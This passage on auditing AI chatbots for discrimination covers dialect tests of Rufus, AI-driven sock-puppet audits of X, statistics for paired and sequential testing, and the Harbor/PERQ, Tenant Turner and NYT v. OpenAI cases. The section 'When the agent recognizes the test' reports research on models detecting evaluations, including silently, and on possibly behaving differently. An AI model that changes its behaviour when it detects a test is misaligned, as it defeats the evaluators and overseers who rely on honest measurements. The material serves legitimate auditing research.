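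In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested a live product by typing questions by hand into Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app. They started from questions that Amazon had published as examples, so these were ordinary requests. A rule-based program rewrote each question in five dialects, including African American English and Singaporean English, and the researchers also made versions in lower case, without punctuation and with typing errors. They cleared the chat history after each of the resulting 720 prompts and marked whether the answer was right.

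Rufus gave more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English. Much of the problem was with questions that left out "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. When a question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got it wrong 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts). When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus searched for other products instead of answering 69% of the time (25 of 36).

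This is about as close as an AI test has come to the classic paired test. The customer wants the same thing in both cases, one feature of the request changes, and the service gets worse. Amazon could address this by training Rufus on sentences without "is". Harvey and colleagues claim only to have shown bias against a way of writing, because a program wrote the dialect. How much that bias harms real speakers depends on how they type when they shop.

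### Software that plays the customer

Typing 720 questions by hand is slow and can't show how a system treats someone over weeks of use, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as testers. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 fake accounts on the social network X for 24 days from Election Day in November 2024. They audited X's live recommendation feed, which is an algorithm but not an agent that talks to customers. The language model GPT-4o operated the accounts, reading each post and deciding whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

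The design applies matched-pair testing to a system that learns from its users. The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with a political outlook and a background drawn from census and survey data, and gave each one 80 accounts. Twenty accounts were a baseline. In each of the other three groups of 20, the researchers changed only one detail: the age, the apparent gender or the location that X could detect. All 80 accounts followed the same instructions, so a difference between the groups would come from how X responded to the changed detail. A test with human volunteers could not isolate that response, because a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old also click on different things.

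Across more than 200,000 views of posts, the average effects of age, gender and location were close to zero. Individual personas showed significant effects about twice as often as chance would produce, but these went in different directions and largely cancelled out in the average, as the effects of sex did in Kline and colleagues' hiring study. At that rate, roughly half of the significant effects may be false alarms, so the study is better evidence that X responds to these details than evidence about any one persona.

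AI testers may not imitate people well. In nearly half of the cases Alexander and colleagues studied, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice, which real groups of people rarely do. Morosini and colleagues argue that such distortions cancel out in their design, because the same caricature operates the account on both sides of each comparison. That holds for testing whether X reacts to a stated age, but not for learning what a real conservative retiree sees on X, since a caricature may click on posts that the retiree would ignore.

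AI can also assist human testers. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 71 people tried to make a shopping agent fail, with and without AI tools that suggested what to type, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The tools raised the average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%, but the testers often accepted the AI's verdicts and drafts with little change. A tester who only approved what the software wrote will have trouble defending a finding if the company disputes it.

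### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a shopping assistant gives helpful replies to 90% of customers who write in standard English and 85% of those who write in another dialect. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap (5% significance). The number of conversations needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

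The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle term measures how much the outcomes vary, and the last is the square of the gap, so small gaps take many conversations to detect. Telling 90% from 88% takes about 3,800 conversations per group.

Matching can reduce the number of tests needed. If the two halves of a pair succeeded or failed independently, their results would differ in 22% of pairs, and the tester would still need nearly 700 pairs. If asking the same question makes the results match more often, so that they differ in only 11% of pairs, about 340 pairs are enough.

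Both calculations assume that every conversation is new evidence. A tester who asks "Is the two-bedroom on the third floor still free?" 680 times learns a lot about one question and almost nothing about the rest. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula for the effective sample size:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of times the tester runs each script, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between runs of the same script. *ρ* is 0 if repeated runs are no more alike than runs of different scripts, and 1 if a script always produces the same result.

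The chat websites that Wang and colleagues tested suggest that *ρ* can be high. When they asked the same question twice, the two answers were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, two unrelated conversations would agree 82% of the time by luck (0.9² + 0.1²). If such an agent repeated itself as reliably as those websites did, *ρ* would be about 0.7. For estimating the agent's overall success rate, 680 conversations would then be worth very different amounts:

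| Design | Effective number of conversations |
|---|---|
| 680 scripts, one run each | 680 |
| 34 scripts, 20 runs each | about 48 |
| 1 script, 680 runs | between 1 and 2 |

Question difficulty affects a matched test less, because both halves of a pair use the same script and a hard question lowers both results. The choice of scripts still matters, because the gap between the groups can vary a great deal from one script to another. Rufus did far worse on sentences without "is", and a tester who happened to choose only sentences with the verb might have found little wrong. The 36 prompts without the verb come from only about nine sentences, each written in four versions ranging from fully punctuated to misspelled. The small number of sentences makes the 69% a rough figure, but it isn't enough reason to dismiss a jump from 6% to 69%.

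Careful researchers account for this in their analysis. Gaebler and colleagues grouped the ratings by the real applicant behind them, and Wang and colleagues treated each question, rather than each run of it, as the unit of evidence. Morosini and colleagues grouped their results by persona. Because they invented only 14 personas, their 200,000 views are much weaker evidence about other kinds of user than the number suggests.

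Having 680 conversations with one leasing assistant is closer to visiting the same rental agent 680 times than to visiting 680 landlords. The results are poor evidence about landlords in general, but they can be excellent evidence against the company that runs the assistant, as long as the questions are varied and realistic. Other buildings that use the assistant may not share a fault found at one building, because each landlord may have changed the settings. A few conversations at each building would show whether it has the same fault.

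### Stopping a test early

A tester who pays for each conversation, or expects the company to close the account, will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But an ordinary significance test keeps the false alarm rate at 5% only if the tester checks the results once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. A tester who checks at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time.

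*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies a family of methods that avoid the problem. They work like a bet against the claim that the agent is fair. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and bets only on pairs in which the agent treated the two names differently. If names make no difference, the agent is equally likely to have favored either one. Before learning which name the agent favored in a pair, the tester stakes a third of the money on the white-sounding one. A correct guess multiplies the money by 4/3, and a wrong one by 2/3.

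In a fair game, this bet gains nothing on average, since ½ × 4/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 1. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of *ever* reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. So the tester can look after every pair, stop on reaching $20, and still have no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm. Take the earlier example of 200 pairs, in which staff served only the white tester 40 times and only the Black tester 20 times. The money would end at

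(4/3)⁴⁰ × (2/3)²⁰ ≈ $30

which is enough to reject the claim of fairness. A tester who never reaches $20 has not shown that the agent is fair, only that the evidence so far is too weak. The tester must also choose the direction of the bet in advance. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which sets out a version for AI models, notes that running two bets in opposite directions doubles the permitted risk of a false alarm. It also warns against betting separately on results that depend on each other. If a tester runs each script 20 times and wants to draw conclusions beyond those scripts, the safe course is to place one bet per script.

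A test can need far fewer requests when the difference is clear. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a betting test to detect whether a service that passes requests to AI models is secretly using a different model from the one it advertises. In simulations where the service diverted 30% of requests to another model, the test detected the substitution more than 99% of the time. It needed about 28 requests on average when the substitute was a different size of model from the same family, and about 68 when it was a different model altogether. When the only change was in how randomly the model picked its words, the test almost never reached a conclusion within its limit of 200 requests.

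These methods also let testers choose their next question based on earlier answers. This helps them find where an agent fails, but a tester who keeps pursuing failures is no longer measuring what an average customer would experience.

### When the agent recognizes the test

Civil rights testers have to hide their purpose. Cen and Alur once suggested, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, that tests of AI don't face this problem, because staff can change their behavior for an auditor, whereas the results of querying an AI system "are guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice. The differences between APIs and chat websites weaken that guarantee, as does growing evidence that models can tell when they are being tested.

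Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, while guessing would give 0.5. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reproduced test recognition in experiments on 37 openly available models from seven families.

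Models may also recognize tests without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. When the institute questioned the models after a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A tester who only searched the transcripts for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

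Developers still use such remarks as a check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam voices suspicion that it is being tested in safety tests and in live traffic. Only a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, stood out. The report adds that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently because of it. Li and colleagues measured only recognition, and they did so by asking models directly, which probably brings out more recognition than models would show unprompted. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* likewise found that how often a model appears to recognize a disguised audit depends on whether the question gives away the answer. There is some evidence that recognition affects behavior. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers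 altered the signals inside a model that correspond to being tested, and its behavior on safety questions changed.

These studies drew their material largely from published benchmarks and safety exercises. An ordinary-request test is probably harder to recognize, because real renters also ask whether a two-bedroom is available. But a thousand near-identical questions from new accounts would alert the company that runs the agent, even if no single message gave the tester away. Morosini and colleagues expected X to suspend accounts it identified as automated, so they added human-like pauses, created the accounts at different times and matched each one's internet address to its supposed location. A company that can spot testers could block them, or give them better service than it gives everyone else.

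Recognizing a paired test mostly helps the company being tested. If the agent or its operator spots both halves of a pair and treats both well, the results will hide a real gap. Recognition could create a false gap only if one half looked more like a test than the other, for example because its name was an obvious choice for a study of discrimination. Testers can guard against that by using many names and varying the wording between pairs while keeping it identical within them. Unequal treatment of matched customers therefore calls for an explanation even if the agent may have recognized the test, but equal treatment is evidence that the agent treats real customers equally only to the extent that the testers passed for real customers.

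## The test of an apartment-leasing chatbot in Illinois

A leasing chatbot that rejects a whole class of renters is much easier to catch than one that serves them slightly worse. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman who pays part of her rent with a federal housing voucher, tried to rent at Northgate Crossing, an apartment complex in Wheeling, northwest of Chicago. According to Open Communities (2024), a fair housing nonprofit in nearby Evanston, the AI leasing agent on the website of the property manager, Harbor Group Management, replied that her voucher would not be accepted. Richardson complained to the nonprofit, which investigated for more than six months. In September 2023, she and the nonprofit sued Harbor, its affiliates and PERQ, the software firm that supplied the chatbot, in federal court.

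### A hundred refusals

Open Communities' announcement of the suit, *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), alleged that Harbor and PERQ had "preprogrammed" the chatbot to detect renters with vouchers and send them a blanket refusal. *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers*, a report by the Chicago public radio station WBEZ, counts more than 100 such replies, while Open Communities wrote of refusals at more than 100 properties. Both counts could be right if the chatbot sent about one refusal per property.

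Replies from a hundred buildings would show how widely the policy applied, while a hundred replies from one building would show little more than the first few. The Housing Rights Initiative, the nonprofit that tested Greystar, had to work much harder to get similar coverage of human staff. Disability Rights Advocates' *Housing Rights Initiative v. 160+ Housing Providers* recounts that the group's testers texted hundreds of Illinois brokers and landlords.

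Open Communities did not say in its announcements who sent the messages, how the senders worded them, or whether anyone sent a matching inquiry without a voucher. Some of the hundred replies may have gone to real renters. The group did not report how many inquiries got a different answer, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from the published totals.

The lack of matched pairs matters little here, because the chatbot gave the voucher as its reason. The number of inquiries is also missing, which would matter more if the replies had varied. Open Communities called the pattern "consistent and clear", which is what a fixed script would produce, but the case settled before a trial could test that description.

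### From vouchers to race

Since January 2023, the Illinois Human Rights Act has protected renters from discrimination based on their source of income, including vouchers, according to *Facing a Housing Discrimination Complaint in Illinois*, a guide for landlords by the law firm Spencer Fane. A written "no vouchers" is therefore nearly enough to prove a violation.

Open Communities, however, presented its lawsuit as a case under the federal Fair Housing Act, which could also apply to Harbor's buildings in other states. The Act covers race, religion, disability and several other traits, but not source of income. The plaintiffs therefore relied on disparate impact, arguing that a rule against vouchers, though neutral on its face, harms Black renters much more than others. The group did accuse the companies of acting intentionally, but the intent it alleged was to refuse vouchers.

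The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). *Artificial Intolerance* (Carroll, 2024) sets out how courts assess them. The plaintiff must first prove that the practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant can then show that the practice serves a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

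Pairing a Black voucher holder with a white one could not have proved the first step, since the chatbot would presumably have refused both. The plaintiffs needed the chatbot's replies to prove the rule existed and housing statistics to show whom it hurt. Open Communities reported that Black residents hold 78% of vouchers in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area.

Those percentages are not quite the right measure, because they also depend on how many renters of each race live there. It is better to ask what share of each group the rule shuts out. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Housing Discrimination Complaint* (2024), filed against the rental site Tenant Turner, has enough data on Memphis to work this out:

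| Memphis renter households | Total, about | With a voucher | Share with a voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 101,600 | 7,233 | 7.1% |
| White | 30,400 | 75 | 0.25% |

A ban on vouchers would shut out Black renters in Memphis at about 29 times the rate of white renters. The complaint gives a higher ratio, 96, because it compares only the numbers of Black and white voucher holders and doesn't adjust for the city having more than three times as many Black renters as white renters.

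Even a ratio of 29 would complete only the first step, and the federal theory was far from certain to succeed. In *Knapp v. Eagle Property Management* (1995), the federal appeals court that covers Illinois rejected a similar claim because federal law leaves landlords free to stay out of the voucher program. The law may also be changing. HUD (2026) proposed to withdraw its disparate impact regulation. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, explains that courts would then decide without it when such claims can succeed. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, still advises landlords to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects.

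### What Harbor and PERQ agreed to

The case lasted four months. On January 23, 2024, Judge Sara Ellis signed a consent decree, a settlement that the court can enforce. The docket entries in Law360's *Harbor Group International* show that she dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring them again, and kept authority over the defendants only to enforce the decree.

Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* reports that Harbor, which says it has 55,000 apartments, agreed not to deny housing to voucher applicants based solely on their source of income. For two years, Harbor would report its voucher applications and denials in Illinois and seven other states to Open Communities. The group would also provide fair housing training and help Harbor and PERQ write the chatbot's replies about vouchers. The parties kept any payment confidential.

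The reporting duty may be more useful than the new replies. A landlord can correct a chatbot's wording and still have a leasing manager reject every voucher applicant. Someone who tests only the chatbot would see an improvement and miss the rejections, which a record of applications and denials could expose. Open Communities began as an outsider with only the chatbot's replies, but the settlement gave it access to the landlord's own numbers.

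PERQ agreed not to provide Harbor or any other client with a leasing assistant whose replies "violate the FHA by automatically denying housing to housing choice voucher applicants". This could change how renters are treated at companies that Open Communities had never tested. Someone who thinks that automatic refusals always violate the federal Act will read the promise as a complete ban, but a client could argue that a particular refusal was lawful and therefore not covered.

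The decree doesn't resolve that argument. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing and said they had settled only to avoid further legal costs. No court decided whether the voucher policy was illegal under the federal Act, whether Harbor had a good business reason for it, or which company was responsible for putting it into the chatbot. No court decided whether the Act applies to a firm like PERQ either, although two months before the suit a federal judge had ruled that the Act did not cover CoreLogic, a tenant-screening company, because landlords made the final decisions. Other landlords can learn from the case how much time and bad publicity a lawsuit might involve, but they can't cite it as a ruling on what their own chatbots may say.

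### What did the inquiries provoke?

Harbor would have had difficulty claiming entrapment, because the inquiries did not create its alleged policy of refusing vouchers. Voucher holders have to find out whether a landlord will take their voucher, and Richardson was refused as a renter before any investigation began. If the chatbot refused everyone with a voucher, as Open Communities alleged, one question was enough to expose the policy, and further questions led to more refusals without making the chatbot more likely to refuse.

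Some companies accuse voucher holders of creating the cases they bring. The Real Deal's *Elliman makes case against Section 8 discrimination lawsuit* (2023) reports that a lawyer for the brokerage Elliman accused Shaniqua Newkirk, who had emailed its agents about apartments, of planning to "manufacture claims". Several agents had not answered, and the lawyer argued that ignoring an email is not discrimination. This defense has some merit when the evidence is an unanswered email, since agents ignore emails for many reasons. It would have helped Harbor little, because its chatbot answered and gave its reason.

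The extraction objection is harder to assess because the payment is secret. An outsider can't tell whether the plaintiffs received modest compensation or enough to make such suits worth bringing for the money alone. The public terms are some evidence against the objection, because most of what Open Communities obtained benefits other voucher holders. It also obtained a continuing role in Harbor's business. A suspicious landlord might count that as a gain, but somebody had to check that the refusals had stopped.

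### Tenant Turner's voucher switch

The case against Tenant Turner, whose software lists rental homes and lets renters book viewings, shows more clearly how a developer and a landlord can share responsibility for a refusal. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's complaint, Tenant Turner built a setting that let each landlord choose whether they wanted inquiries from voucher holders, then scored renters from 1 to 10 on their answers to screening questions and let those who scored at least 6 book a viewing.

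In this case, the testers did use matched pairs. In 2019 the Alliance created two profiles and used each to request a viewing of the same rental in Washington, D.C. The profile with a voucher got a screen that began "Sorry" and listed the property's restrictions, while the site sent the other profile's request to the property manager. In December 2021 two testers saw a similar difference on the same day for a home in Charlotte, North Carolina.

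From late 2021, the Alliance and two Pennsylvania groups made more than 50 further inquiries, and 45 testers with vouchers were unable to book. These results don't measure how common the restriction was, because the testers had picked listings that advertised it. To measure that, the Alliance examined all the site's listings in five separate months and found more than 4,000 that excluded voucher holders, including some in 54 cities and counties that ban discrimination based on source of income.

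Tenant Turner had already settled a similar case with the Massachusetts attorney general in April 2022, agreeing to stop offering such features there. The three groups alleged that it still offered them elsewhere, which suggests why it mattered that PERQ's promise covered all of its clients.

The second settlement came in July 2026. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement to Strengthen Fair Housing* (2026) says Tenant Turner had already removed the functions that could keep voucher holders from booking. The company also agreed to adopt an equal opportunity policy, train its staff, require new advertisers to certify that they obey fair housing law, and pay the three groups $85,000. Tenant Turner admitted no liability and argued that voucher holders could always have contacted landlords directly.

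Anyone can check this change by trying to book a viewing with a voucher, whereas checking a chatbot's replies takes many conversations. But a landlord can still reject the renter after the viewing, and the announced terms do not include reporting of denials like Harbor's.

### When the reply is not a refusal

Tenant Turner's refusals had become vaguer before the company removed the feature. In September 2023 two testers in Philadelphia got a message that they could not book automatically "due to one or more of this property's rental requirements." The listings still excluded voucher holders, so the testers could guess that their vouchers were the reason. Without the listings, the message could have referred to income or pets, and the testers would have had to send a matched inquiry without a voucher to find the reason.

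Chatbots that compose their own replies make the same problem harder. Spencer Fane's *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026), written for landlords, notes that many leasing chatbots now combine fixed rules with generative AI, so two people who ask similar questions may get answers that differ in tone or detail. Suppose a chatbot offers one voucher holder a viewing on Tuesday and sends another a link to the rental criteria. Neither reply is a refusal, and the difference could be due to race, the wording of the question or chance. To find the cause, testers would need many matched conversations and a consistent way to score how helpful each reply was. A chatbot that ranks apartments would be even harder to test, because a renter who sees the best ones at the bottom of the list has no reason to suspect that other renters see them in a better position.

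The Harbor case did not test any of this. It showed that an outside group can expose a written rule. Small differences in service, like those HUD measured among human agents in 2012, would be much harder to prove.

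## Entrapment: revealing a fault or producing one

Harbor had little basis for claiming entrapment. Companies have a stronger case when a tester coaxes a chatbot for hours, or makes thousands of attempts and publishes the worst reply. Entrapment is a defense in US criminal law, and it rarely protects a business against private testers. But the judges who shaped it distinguished how ready the target was to misbehave from how hard somebody pushed, and both questions also matter for AI agents.

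### Readiness and pressure in criminal law

In 1930 a federal Prohibition agent posing as a tourist visited a North Carolina man named Sorrells and asked for liquor. Sorrells said he had none. The agent kept asking as they talked about having served in the same army division in the First World War, and eventually Sorrells went out and came back with half a gallon of whiskey. In *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court held that the jury should have considered whether this was entrapment. Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that Congress had not meant to punish otherwise innocent people whom the government had lured into crime. On this view, the main question is whether the defendant was predisposed, meaning ready to commit the offense before any inducement. Justice Roberts wanted courts to judge the police's conduct instead, and to refuse a conviction if officers had instigated the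 crime, whatever the defendant's character.

The Court kept the predisposition test in *Sherman v. United States* (1958). A government informer met Sherman at the office of a doctor who was treating both men for drug addiction. The informer said his own treatment was failing and repeatedly asked Sherman for a source of narcotics, until Sherman gave in. Prosecutors pointed to Sherman's two earlier drug convictions, but the Court held that these convictions, nine and five years old, did not show he was ready to sell.

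In *United States v. Russell* (1973), an undercover agent supplied a scarce ingredient for making methamphetamine. The Court upheld the conviction because the defendants had been making the drug before he arrived, though it left open whether outrageous police conduct might bar a prosecution. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents wrote to a Nebraska farmer for 26 months, under the names of five invented organizations and a pen pal, before he ordered child pornography by mail. The Court threw out his conviction because prosecutors had to prove that he was ready to break the law before the government first approached him, and they could not rely on a readiness that the government's letters might have created.

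Federal courts still ask whether the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime. California and some other states use a test closer to Roberts's view, asking whether the officers' methods would have led a normally law-abiding person to offend. Under either test, an entrapment defense requires some inducement, and an officer who merely offers to buy drugs from a dealer has provided only an opportunity.

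A landlord who faces a private tester in a civil case therefore has several problems claiming entrapment. The defense protects people from criminal punishment. California's Supreme Court has extended it to hearings where professionals can lose their licenses, but a housing lawsuit seeks damages or a change of policy. The defense also applies to inducement by government agents and those who work for them. Nonprofit testers are usually neither, unlike the Justice Department's testers or the New Mexico investigators whose decoy accounts figured in the state's trial against Meta. Finally, asking to see a two-bedroom apartment does not induce anyone to discriminate.

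Matched pairs strengthen this last point, even if both testers are unusually persistent. If a leasing assistant gives way to only one of them, their persistence explains why it gave way, but not why it treated them differently.

### Can anyone entrap an AI agent?

The philosophers Hill, McLeod and Tanyi offered a definition in *The Concept of Entrapment* (2018) that also covers traps set by private people. They deliberately left open whether entrapment is wrong, so that people who disagree about its ethics can at least agree on what they are discussing. The table applies their conditions, in simplified form, to two tests of an AI agent:

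| Condition for entrapment | Paired test with an ordinary request | Long search for a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The tester plans for the target to commit the act | Usually not: the tester wants to find out whether it will | Yes |
| The act is criminal, immoral or embarrassing | Yes, if the agent discriminates | Yes |
| The tester brings the act about by asking, persuading or urging | No: the tester asks for an apartment | Yes |
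| The tester intends evidence to link the act to the target | Yes | Yes |
| The tester intends to prosecute or expose the target | Yes | Yes |

The long search seems to meet every condition only because "target" refers both to the AI agent the tester persuades and to the company the tester exposes. In *Sherman*, the same man gave in and went to prison. Here the agent gave in, but it cannot go to prison and embarrassment probably means nothing to it, while nobody at the company gave in to the tester. If "target" must mean the same party throughout, the tester has entrapped neither the agent nor the company in the full sense.

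A business can still reasonably object to being blamed for something its product would almost never do without a tester's efforts. Evidence can settle this objection, because an AI agent's predisposition can be defined as its base rate, meaning how often it fails under ordinary requests. Nobody could rerun Sherman's life a thousand times without the informer to measure his readiness to sell drugs, but a tester can come close to doing that with a chatbot by repeatedly sending it ordinary requests.

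Repetition also works differently on a machine. When the informer asked Sherman a fourth time, Sherman had already refused three times and was wearing down. A tester who asks a chatbot the same question from four new accounts, with no shared memory, doesn't wear it down. Each conversation is another draw from the same distribution, so any fault the tester finds was already there. Pressure within a single conversation is more like what happened to Sherman, because each reply depends on what came before.

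### The companies' argument, premise by premise

When companies call a finding manufactured, they are usually making an argument like this:

1. The fault appeared only because the tester engineered it.
2. A fault that a tester had to engineer says nothing about ordinary use.
3. So the finding should not count against the company.

The word "only" in the first premise makes it a strong claim. A tester who needed a thousand attempts to get one failure may have found a one-in-a-thousand fault. If the prompts were ordinary, customers are running into the same fault. To check, someone has to send the agent ordinary requests and count the failures.

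A small check is not enough to rule out rare failures. If an agent fails 1% of ordinary requests, a company that sends it 300 of them will still see no failures about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, after *n* independent tests with no failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests.

A rate that low can still matter. If a leasing assistant handles 200,000 inquiries a month and fails in 1 of every 10,000, it fails 20 people a month. The failures may also be concentrated in one group, which the overall rate would not show. Suppose 2,000 of the inquiries come from voucher holders and all 20 failures are among them. The assistant then fails 1% of voucher holders, a hundred times the overall rate.

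Honest testers also have a reason to search for prompts that trigger a fault. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and few nonprofits can afford that. Trying harder prompts first is a sensible way to find out what kind of fault exists, as long as the tester then estimates how often ordinary customers encounter it or admits to not knowing.

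The second premise is right about frequency, since a long search reveals almost nothing about how often customers see a bad reply. But an engineered fault can reveal something fixed about the system, such as a confidential document it has stored, or show that one agent is weaker than others. Roberts's question about methods is useful for that comparison. If the same pressure makes one company's assistant fail in 12 of 40 conversations and a rival's in none, the first company cannot blame the whole result on the tester's methods.

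Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also depends on assuming that a company is responsible only for what happens in ordinary use. That is reasonable if the only person affected is the one who provoked the fault. An adult who spends an evening tricking a shopping assistant into writing a rude limerick hasn't suffered any harm worth reporting. The assumption is much less reasonable when a thief can use the fault to read other tenants' bank details. The thief will also search for a prompt that works, and the tenants did nothing to provoke the fault.

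### The charge that the *Times* "hacked" ChatGPT

A long public dispute over whether evidence was engineered began in December 2023, when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles to train AI models. Exhibit J to its complaint contained a hundred examples in which OpenAI's GPT-4 reproduced *Times* articles almost word for word. Within two weeks, OpenAI called such "regurgitation" a rare bug and suggested that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts and picked its examples from many attempts (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'*).

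In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the *Times* had paid someone to hack ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024). OpenAI called the outputs "highly anomalous" and said they had taken tens of thousands of attempts. By hacking, OpenAI meant writing prompts, and it did not allege that anyone had broken into its computers. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024), the *Times* answered that it had used the first few words or sentences of its own articles as prompts and that OpenAI was blaming it for detecting the copying.

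Both accounts could be true, because the *Times* was describing its prompts and OpenAI was describing the number of attempts, and a simple prompt can still take many tries. A large number of tries wouldn't make the fault negligible either. If 30,000 attempts produced the hundred published examples, the model reproduced an article at least once in every 300 attempts on average. That would be a high rate for a customer's ordinary question, but few customers begin by pasting in the opening of a news article. The two sides never agreed on the facts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported that in March 2026, more than two years after the complaint, OpenAI was still asking a judge to order the *Times* to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit.

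The examples helped the case proceed. The *Times* and other publishers had argued, among other things, that ChatGPT's users infringed copyright and that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to it. The companies cited *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998), in which the only person a legal publisher could name who had used a rival's CD-ROMs to recreate its books was its own lawyer, who had done so for the lawsuit. The appeals court held that this was not enough. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court for the Southern District of New York distinguished that case because it had reached a later stage, when a plaintiff needs evidence. At the outset, the publishers only had to make user infringement plausible. He found that more than a hundred pages of examples, together with allegations of widely publicized cases involving real users, met that standard.

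Another New York judge reached the same result in November 2025 in a case against the AI company Cohere. The publishers relied on 75 examples from their own investigators, and Cohere objected that the investigators had broken its terms of service to get them. The judge did not think this mattered yet. *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits, agrees but expects the objection to matter much more at trial, since a fault that only a skilled investigator can produce suggests that the company's safeguards work. That reasoning seems right for claims about what users do.

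The *Times* case will not test that prediction on its original theory of contributory infringement. In *Cox v. Sony*, which Microsoft (2026) quoted to the court, the Supreme Court held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. In August 2026, Judge Stein dismissed the claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). By then, no court had decided whether the work of the *Times*'s hired prompter proved anything about real readers.

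### What 20 million real conversations contained

The lawsuit did yield a measurement of the base rate, which outside testers almost never get. The publishers had asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs and settled for the 20 million that OpenAI offered. OpenAI then proposed to search those logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but two judges rejected the proposal, according to the National Law Review. Their decision matters for the entrapment question because calculating a rate also requires the conversations that did not involve the publishers' work.

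OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, sets these real conversations beside several experiments:

| Evidence, as OpenAI describes it | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, searched by OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim reproductions |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | More than 68,000 replies | None |
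| OpenAI's adversarial prompts, aimed at 19 articles | More than 9,400 prompts | On average, 2.3% of an article's text |
| The publishers' own attempts to force reproduction | More than 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of articles, and on average under 4.4% of the text of those |

Twenty-four in 20 million is 1.2 per million. OpenAI adds that the publishers' experts found even lower rates, and that the longest passages were 29 and 43 words. These figures strongly support its claim that the fault hardly ever appears in ordinary use. OpenAI also says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation, there would be about 1,200 reproductions a week, but most would be no longer than a sentence or two, so few readers would cancel a subscription because of them.

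The clean result is weaker than 68,000 replies makes it sound, because those replies cover only 710 articles. Repeated replies about one article are not independent evidence about the others, so the safer sample size is 710. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 0.4% of the disputed articles might still be open to this kind of prompt. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* puts the number in dispute at 10.8 million, so 0.4% would be more than 40,000 articles.

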